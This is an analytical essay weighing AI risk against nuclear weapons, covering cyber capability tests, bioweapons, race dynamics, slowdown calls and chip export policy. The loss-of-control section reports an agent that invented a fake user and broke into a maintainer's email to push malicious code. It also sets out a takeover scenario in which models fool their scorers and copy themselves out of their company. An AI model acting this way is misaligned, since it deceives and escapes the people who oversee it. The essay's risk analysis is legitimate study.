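In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They called for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Klyman and Piliero note that Elon Musk went further, calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons.

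The statement put AI on the same list as nuclear war, but it gave no probability and didn't describe how AI could cause extinction. Someone who thought the chance was one in a hundred could have signed it honestly. It is good evidence that many of the people who knew the technology best took the danger seriously. Whether they were right to do so depends on the specific ways AI could cause extinction.

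### Cyberattack

An attacker who wants to kill people through computers first needs a way in, such as a software flaw or a stolen password. The attacker then collects more passwords and permissions from the first machine, moves on to other machines, and looks for ones that control something physical, such as a power grid. Next, the attacker has to damage the equipment in a way that its operators cannot quickly repair. People would die afterwards, in hospitals without electricity or cities without clean water. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. To kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, an attack would probably have to keep the power off for weeks across a large region.

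AI has recently become very good at the first part of this route. In April 2026, a model for the first time completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke through it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

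The institute had spent five months on the network, with help from a security firm, and had expected it to hold for much longer. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns* explains that a model reaches this level if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended real systems by itself.

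The models faced fewer obstacles in the test than a real attacker would. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that anyone with the public version can break into a real company. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

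These are good reasons not to expect a wave of break-ins by Astra's ordinary users. They are less reassuring about a thief who steals the model's weights, or about a future model of similar ability that anyone can download. Klyman and Piliero point out that people can remove a model's safeguards easily and cheaply by training it a little further. The missing security team is a more lasting limitation, because real defenders would catch some attacks whichever model the attacker used.

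Outside the laboratory, the effects have been milder so far. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). That month the agency's head warned that old weaknesses, which organisations had tolerated for too long, could now be found and exploited on a huge scale (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

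The same ability helps defenders, and the developers of the Linux operating system's core fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But an attacker can let an AI agent loose on a network without caring what it breaks, while the people who run the network have to keep it working. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could kill people, but the evidence so far doesn't connect them to anything like Gates's billion deaths.

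### Biological weapons

An engineered disease has a much clearer path to mass death, because infection is a chain reaction. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each patient infects, much as physicists use k for fissions. If R stays at 2, the thirtieth round of infections alone reaches 2³⁰ people, or about a billion. In practice R falls as people become immune or stay at home. Even so, the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than a hundred times the toll at Hiroshima.

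To start such an epidemic on purpose, someone has to choose a dangerous virus or bacterium, obtain it or build it from DNA, grow enough of it, keep it alive and spread it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. In one, it sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax over Tokyo. AI could give a group like this some of the expertise it lacks, for example by explaining why a culture keeps dying, but the group would still need a laboratory and materials.

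Klyman and Piliero observe that a system that helps chemists design new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. That danger is real but smaller in scale, because killing millions would require something contagious, and a toxin does not spread from one victim to the next.

In May 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic scientific training significant help with such weapons. Researchers can test whether a model answers a virologist's questions well, or whether novices do better at harmless laboratory work with its help, but they can't safely test whether a novice could cause an epidemic. The possible harm is therefore on a nuclear scale, but researchers still know little about how much more likely AI makes it.

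### Loss of control

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, later headed safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He means that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that Christiano considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could no longer keep the planet habitable.

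In this scenario nobody needs to want the harm. It would go roughly like this:

1. Training rewards a model for high scores. A model can get these by doing what people want, but also by fooling whoever does the scoring.
2. AI systems take over more and more of the work of building better AI. Progress speeds up until the systems are much more capable than the people who supervise them.
3. Many copies of such a system work inside an AI company. They pursue something other than what the company intended and gain control of its computers.
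4. They copy themselves to machines outside the company, spread through the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and become strong enough to overthrow a government.

The last two steps follow Häggström's (2026) summary in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. According to Häggström, Christiano thinks all this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months but stresses how uncertain the timing is.

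Christiano has given several probabilities. If developers go as fast as they can, he told the Toronto audience, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". A week later he said that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). The two figures may look inconsistent. A constant yearly risk h that adds up to one half over three years has to satisfy

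1 − (1 − h)³ = 0.5

which makes h about 21%. But the 10% allows for the possibility that developers slow down. If they do not, he puts next year's risk at "significantly more than" 10%, and he expects much of the three-year risk to come later.

Some evidence supports the first two steps. For the first, Christiano cites a test by the AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude put malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that when a human maintainer obstructed the agent, it invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. For the second, Christiano cites the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

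The later steps have no such evidence behind them. Deceiving one programmer is much easier than keeping control of a company's computers after the staff notice. Nobody has seen a takeover or a near miss that could be used to check a figure like 10%, so the figure is one expert's judgement. Still, a sceptic has to explain where the sequence would stop. "People will notice and switch it off" is a reasonable answer today, but it is less convincing for systems that think faster than their supervisors and can copy themselves. Christiano also doubts that companies' safety checks would catch the problem in time.

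### Slow social damage and nuclear winter

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than a nuclear attack. In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished by Stanford University, they say that AI, like nuclear winter, disrupts systems the whole world depends on, and that one disruption sets off others in ways that are hard to predict. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race.

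Their examples are disinformation, polarisation and fake images and recordings, which weaken people's shared sense of what is true. None of these kills many people directly, but they could cause many deaths by making another disaster worse. In a pandemic, people who no longer trust health officials may refuse a vaccine, and in a crisis between two nuclear powers, a convincing forgery might lead one to misread the other. The number of deaths would then depend on the state of the press, the health service and relations between the governments. AI would be one of several causes, and historians might never agree on how much it contributed.

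The essay is right that much of AI's harm depends on social conditions. This is also true of the cyberattacks described above, which do the most damage where organisations have neglected repairs. But the essay's comparison with nuclear winter is not reassuring, because on Xia's estimate nuclear winter would kill far more people than the explosions. A harm can be enormous even if it is gradual, uncertain and dependent on how societies respond. The essay's examples also date from early 2024, when no model could break into a well-defended network and sudden harm from AI was harder to imagine than it is now.

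### The absence of mass deaths

AI has never killed people on the scale of Hiroshima. Neither had nuclear weapons before August 1945, so the lack of past deaths doesn't rule out future ones. But people could make the same argument about a danger that never arrives, which leaves the question of how much evidence we can draw from the years without such a disaster since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

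If AI had a constant 20% chance each year of causing a mass-death disaster, the chance of four years without one would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Four years without a disaster are therefore quite compatible with a very high risk. The yearly risk would have to be above about 53% for the chance of four such years to fall below one in twenty. The real evidence is weaker still, because the risk has not been constant. A model that could break through Zero Energy has existed for only months, and the years before it provide little evidence about what such models make possible.

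The lack of deaths is evidence against the claim that AI is *already* as destructive as nuclear weapons. In 1945 the bomb's makers could also point to a measured physical process and the Trinity test explosion. People who warn of a billion deaths from AI have no equivalent test.

### Weapons and agents

A nuclear weapon has no goals, so although it can go off by accident, it cannot look for a way around its locks. The Modern War Institute's essay observes that even the imagined doomsday device of the Cold War, which would launch a nuclear attack automatically, was a crude object rather than an actor that might have a will of its own. Nuclear security therefore means controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

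This difference matters as long as people give an AI agent a task and the agent chooses the steps, even if it has nothing like a human will. Claude, for example, invented a second user on GitHub without being told to. Models from four companies also got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

This difference matters for some conclusions people draw from nuclear history. Deterrence works, when it does, because leaders fear retaliation, and there is little reason to expect that a threat to bomb a city would restrain an AI system that does not value the city. The difference adds a way for harm to happen that nuclear weapons never had, so it does not make AI less dangerous. For now, it also limits how well anyone can use the history of nuclear weapons to estimate how likely that harm is.

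### Launching a missile and releasing a model

A bomb does most of its harm when someone uses it. A missile can sit in its silo for forty years without killing anyone. But a great many people use a public AI model from the day it is released, most of them for something harmless or useful.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares the American president with the heads of leading AI companies. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and millions could die within half an hour. The company heads also make decisions as individuals that could harm millions of people, but that harm would come later, through users who turn the model to malicious ends. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful where it draws attention to how much power one person holds. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear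 weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to use them.

*The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs that Gibbons quotes, argues that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Refusing to release a model might deny people a medicine or a working computer program, while refusing to launch a missile does not. "Never use it" is therefore a sensible rule for the bomb, but following it with AI would mean giving up much more. However, a company that keeps its model on its own computers can add safeguards or cut off a user after release, whereas nobody can call back a ballistic missile. The company loses that advantage if it publishes the model's weights.

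The comparison with a launch order works best for misuse, because outsiders need access to the model before they can do harm. It works less well for loss of control, because in Christiano's scenario the dangerous systems are already at work inside the company, and the takeover could begin before anyone decides on a release. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this concern. SecurityWeek reported that when early tests suggested Astra might reach the "Critical" level, OpenAI suspended internal development work that lacked its new security controls, well before the public could use the model.

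## Whether AI can be undone, and whether someone would build it anyway

"The genie is out of the bottle" can mean that people cannot unlearn how to build a technology, that nobody can recall existing copies, that governments and companies will never give it up, or that a rival will build it if we do not. Buffett's remarks do not distinguish between these claims, and the ones that apply to AI are not all the same as the ones that apply to nuclear weapons.

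### Unlearning how to build it

The physics of fission is in every university library and will stay there, but building a bomb takes more than physics. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that it also takes tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If weapon designers retire without training anyone, their skill goes with them, and a country that later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent part of it. They wrote that people could uninvent nuclear weapons in this "important (though qualified) sense".

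*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of research on nuclear weapons, recalls that the Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated how hard the bomb would be to design. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the design work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet physicists still took four years to copy it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

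These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because neither country could test a plutonium bomb before it had plutonium. The first Soviet production reactor started in 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, and the first British one in 1950, two years before the British test. Lack of material could explain most of the wait. An American experiment of the 1960s also counts against the two sociologists' argument. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory picked three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. After about two and a half years they had a credible design. They never had to build it, and much of the skill MacKenzie and Spinardi have in mind lies in building and testing. But the sociologists accept that people willing to take short cuts could build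 a crude bomb fairly quickly.

So the skill can fade a good deal without disappearing. This matters for disarmament because some strategists hope that countries without bombs could still deter each other by being able to rebuild them. The arms control analyst Christopher Ford doubts this, warning in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* that a former nuclear power may find weapons design "terribly hard to re-learn". *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, with disarmament becoming harder to reverse as a country takes apart the materials, institutions and skills that produced its weapons.

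Explicit and tacit knowledge divide differently in AI than in nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that Spinardi and MacKenzie define explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as information that people can store and copy by impersonal means "such as in written documents or computer files". Model weights are such a file, so whoever copies them gets skills that nobody has put into words. By contrast, Fuchs's Soviet contacts got a drawing without the skill of the people who made the parts.

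Making a new frontier model still takes people with practical knowledge, such as what to do when a training run goes wrong. If the AI companies closed, that knowledge would fade, though probably more slowly than knowledge of bomb design, because much of it is already in published papers and code and existing models can help write the software.

### Calling back the copies

A warhead is a physical object, and the government that owns it can take it apart. The world's stock has fallen to about 12,000 since its peak in the 1980s.

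South Africa got rid of all its warheads. During the 1980s it secretly built six uranium bombs of a simple design, and it had started on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Workers dismantled the bombs in 1990 and 1991, melted down the uranium parts and destroyed most of the technical documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in 1993. IAEA inspectors compared the uranium with the production records and found no sign that any was missing. But South Africa kept the uranium, which is the hardest part of a bomb to get.

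A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can delete them, but once a developer has published the weights, nobody can delete every copy. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Each version is a separate file that its owner can copy.

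On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on Chinese models in American products (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the foreword, they recall the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace". They think copies of an AI model will be much harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

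Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen warned that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword is less definite. It describes those years and billions as a general pattern, drawn from Huawei and ZTE, that they see emerging again in AI. For the models themselves, they write that replacing the modified versions "can take months of work". That would be a nuisance for Airbnb or DoorDash, two of the companies they investigated, but adopting the models would be far from irreversible.

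Replacing a model is also much easier than recalling it. If every American company dropped Chinese models, the copies elsewhere would still work. The chairmen's most worrying example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September an American developer reported that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months before. Zhipu has published the weights, and the chairmen estimate that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, so Buffett's image is accurate for this model.

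The claim that AI cannot be undone is not accurate for models that nobody has trained yet. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* explains that running a published model costs little, but the data centres and training runs behind larger ones cost massive sums. If every developer stopped training new frontier models, the published ones would stay roughly as capable as they are now, although users could improve them somewhat with extra training and better tools.

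The time for such a decision is short, because models with published weights soon gain the abilities of frontier models. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. An ability that only one American company's models have today may well be available to everyone within a year.

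### Giving it up

De Klerk had several reasons to give up the bomb. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. Critics suspect that it also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black majority government. South Africa shows that a state can give up nuclear weapons it built itself, but no other country has done so. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many experts expected in the 1960s.

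None of this required anyone to forget how a bomb works. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* illustrates this with some ideas from Edward Teller, known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, such as melting Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs. People can still read about that idea in libraries, but nobody acts on it.

South Africans lost nothing in their daily lives when their country gave up its nuclear bombs, whereas giving up AI would take away a tool that many people use at work every day. People are therefore very unlikely to give up AI completely. A halt at the current level would demand much less of users, who would keep the models they have. Investors who have already paid for the next models would lose more, as would any government that believes a rival will not halt.

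### A new Manhattan Project

Officials have used that belief to argue for speed. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Three months later Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting the national laboratory at Oak Ridge, where the original project enriched uranium.

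Gibbons thinks comparisons like these are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks the American government needs to create space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. But a crash programme is meant to move as fast as possible, because its organisers believe every month of delay helps the enemy.

The historian Adam Tooze raised different objections in a Financial Times column in October 2026. He thinks the comparison makes the present look better than it is. The Manhattan Project was part of a war against fascism, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, gave even its moral dilemmas a certain dignity. The project's bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. Danger on the scale people now discuss in Silicon Valley came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

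Tooze mainly contrasts how nuclear weapons and AI were funded. The Manhattan Project was government industrial policy, and the United States had spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race by 1996. AI grew out of commercial search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first paid for it from their own cash and now depend increasingly on Wall Street. Its leading figures are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe and ask for rules, people immediately suspect them of protecting their market position.

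This is a strong objection to calling AI "Manhattan Project 2", but it does not settle whether a rival would go ahead. It changes who has to agree to stop. President Roosevelt could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order. A president who wanted to halt frontier AI would need legal power over several companies that have investors and lenders to satisfy. But governments routinely regulate companies, which is usually easier than persuading a hostile state.

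Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds more continuity between AI and the bomb. He asks why people at AI companies keep building something that many of them think might destroy civilisation, and looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Several of the bomb's makers thought science could not be stopped. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, realised in spring 1941 that some country would build the bomb sooner or later, and said in 1969 that he had taken sleeping pills every night since. Others thought the enemy would build it. States also wanted the bomb as a mark of national power.

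Tallarita's most interesting explanation for why people build dangerous technology is that they can understand a danger without quite believing in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not think this likely. Tallarita sees the same tendency in himself. He read about the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered his friends about them for years, but he has not changed how he lives.

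From these parallels he concludes that superintelligence, if it is feasible, will very probably be built. The evidence is one-sided, because a history of a bomb that was built will be full of people who had reasons to build it. The German programme had physicists with much the same knowledge and curiosity, but it did not produce a bomb. The belief that nobody can stop a technology also helps to make itself true, since people who hold it do not try. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders push this belief, along with the idea that only they can keep humanity safe from their creations.

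### The German bomb

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Tallarita quotes a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote for the British government in 1940. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians. But they also thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing one, and that since no shelter would protect against it, the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

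Germany had a uranium project, but it was much smaller than the American one. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war and handed the work to civilian researchers. They continued small reactor experiments but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, which began in earnest that summer, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had done.

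Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left that December. He later said he had joined only because he thought the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb, and that he had no reason to stay once it was clear Germany had none. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. He recalled that colleagues who stayed often wanted to see whether their calculations were right, or thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan.

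The people who started this race were sincere, and on the evidence of 1940 they were right to be afraid. But they mistakenly held on to that fear for years without much new evidence about the other side. By the time the evidence came, the project had momentum and other purposes. Russell Alexander asked his fellow advisers on swine flu what new information would change their minds. That would have been a good question to ask at Los Alamos in 1943, where Rotblat seems to have been almost the only person with an answer.

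Germany failed to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union, which had a small atomic project from 1943, would probably have built one eventually even without Fuchs's espionage. Still, the fact that someone will build a technology one day is not a reason to rush unless an enemy is about to build it. With AI, even a few years' delay might be valuable, because researchers could use the time to learn how to control the systems.

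### The Manhattan Trap

Some researchers think that racing to build superintelligence would be a mistake even for a country with a real rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the racers' assumptions that the first state to get superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

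If superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. The rival would not attack if it failed to see what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It might not attack if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for something so large. It also might not attack if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. A later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), adds that such a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

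The second danger is losing control of the system. An AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves so fast that no rival can catch up, and improvement that fast leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Finally, a group that controls a system stronger than any army could also use it at home. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory might therefore end the democracy it was meant to protect.

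They describe the choice between racing and holding back with a small table of made-up scores. One country's scores look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

(In the paper's own table the 0 and the 2 seem to have changed places. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the text.)

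If the rival holds back, holding back is better, by 10 to 2. If the rival races, racing is better, by 1 to 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then has an expected score of 10p, and racing has 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when

10p > 1 + p

that is, when p is above 1/9. With these scores, a country should race only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will.

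Katzke and Futerman chose the scores for illustration, so the 89% is illustrative too. Their argument depends on a country scoring higher when neither side races (10) than when it wins alone (2). If winning alone scored 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races even though both would be better off if neither did. The disagreement is therefore over whether a country that wins the race ends up better off than it would be with no race. A president who expects to keep control of the winning system will probably think it does. A table of scores won't change that view, but evidence about how well developers can control such systems might.

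A government's decision also depends on what it believes about its rival. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead. If inspections or good intelligence lowered its estimate for China to 5%, the same government would stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also think self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

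China is a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany was with the bomb, but its goal may not be the one Washington assumes. In testimony to the commission that had called for a new Manhattan Project, Lohn (2026) said that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, whereas China is trying to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. If Lohn is right, an American crash programme could prompt China to start racing for the most capable systems too. The House chairmen are more suspicious of Chinese intentions, but they also say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on this, slowing American progress at the frontier would slow China too, making it less certain that China would build advanced AI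 anyway.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026, several people who had taken part in the AI race objected to its pace. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

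On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned. He had left OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Philbrick, 2026). His resignation only partly resembles Rotblat's. Coxon resigned publicly when rivals clearly existed, whereas Rotblat left because the rival turned out not to exist and did not discuss his reasons publicly until much later.

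Within days, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. Amodei also wanted a waiver from American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

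The difficulties appeared just as quickly. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI. The consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

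In Katzke and Futerman's terms, a public promise is a weak way to build trust, because breaking it damages only the promiser's reputation. The lawsuit made even such promises riskier for the companies. The executives' statements fit a trust dilemma, since each offers to slow down if the others do. But an executive who expects the others to refuse can make the same offer without expecting to have to slow down, so the offers are poor evidence of willingness to stop.

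It is better evidence when a company gives something up before its rivals act, but this has rarely happened. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing for the year while it continued its safety work, and it had earlier suspended some internal work on Astra. These steps show that a company can hold back a little on its own, but they did not slow the field. The leading companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn.

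In December, Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier development only if it were global, included China, and others could verify it, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Katzke and Futerman think verification could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary civilian AI. That is doubtful as long as companies can train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers.

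## Whether AI can be controlled as nuclear materials are

Nuclear inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium rather than knowledge of physics, because nobody can build a bomb without one of those materials. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, and in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Nvidia argued in public about how similar the two are.

### The dispute over chips

Since 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a matching rule in January 2026.

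That month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei called the sales "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported. In the same sentence, he compared the policy to bragging that Boeing had made the casings, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026).

Amodei expects that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a nation three years behind might then be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. In a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, he said that whether companies in China keep making near-frontier models depends on how many chips they can get. He also argued that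 if the United States and China were evenly matched, each would have good reason to keep pushing ahead. On this view, a clear American lead makes the race less dangerous.

Jensen Huang gave his fullest answer in April, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called Amodei's comparison "lunacy", and when Patel proposed a milder one, between computing power and enriched uranium, he called that "lousy". He said Nvidia sells "a chip that they [the Chinese] can make themselves". He argued that China already has plenty of computing power and can use more chips where its own are weaker, because it has energy to spare. He also said Anthropic used a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power to train Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding software flaws.

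Huang also thinks a ban would backfire. He said half of the world's AI developers are in China. He argues that if they have to write for Huawei's chips, their open models will run best on them, and countries that adopt the models will buy the hardware too. He wants to prevent misuse through talks with Chinese researchers and officials. He agrees that American companies should get the best chips first, and he does not want to sell China everything.

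Patel replied that Chinese factories are stuck with older manufacturing methods and, on some estimates, produce a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. Because Anthropic reached Mythos first, American companies had time to repair their software. Quantity also matters, since a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. Patel also asked how Chinese companies could want Nvidia's chips because they are better, yet do just as well without them. Huang said that people with no better option take the one they have. This explains why Chinese companies would buy from Huawei, but not why better chips wouldn't help them train better models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, adds that while chips are in short supply, every chip sold to China is one that an American company cannot buy.

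Huang and Amodei both have money at stake. In 2025 Huang estimated China's AI market at $50 billion, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who want the chips, and it needs scarce chips itself. But Amodei was also criticising an investor, since Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. thezvi attacks Huang's position despite owning Nvidia shares.

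At Stanford, Huang called the comparison with atomic bombs "stupid". He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes the passage at length). This is a good answer to the literal wording of the Davos remark but a weaker one to Patel's version, because uranium also has harmless uses and most of those billion people own a gaming card rather than a rack of H200s.

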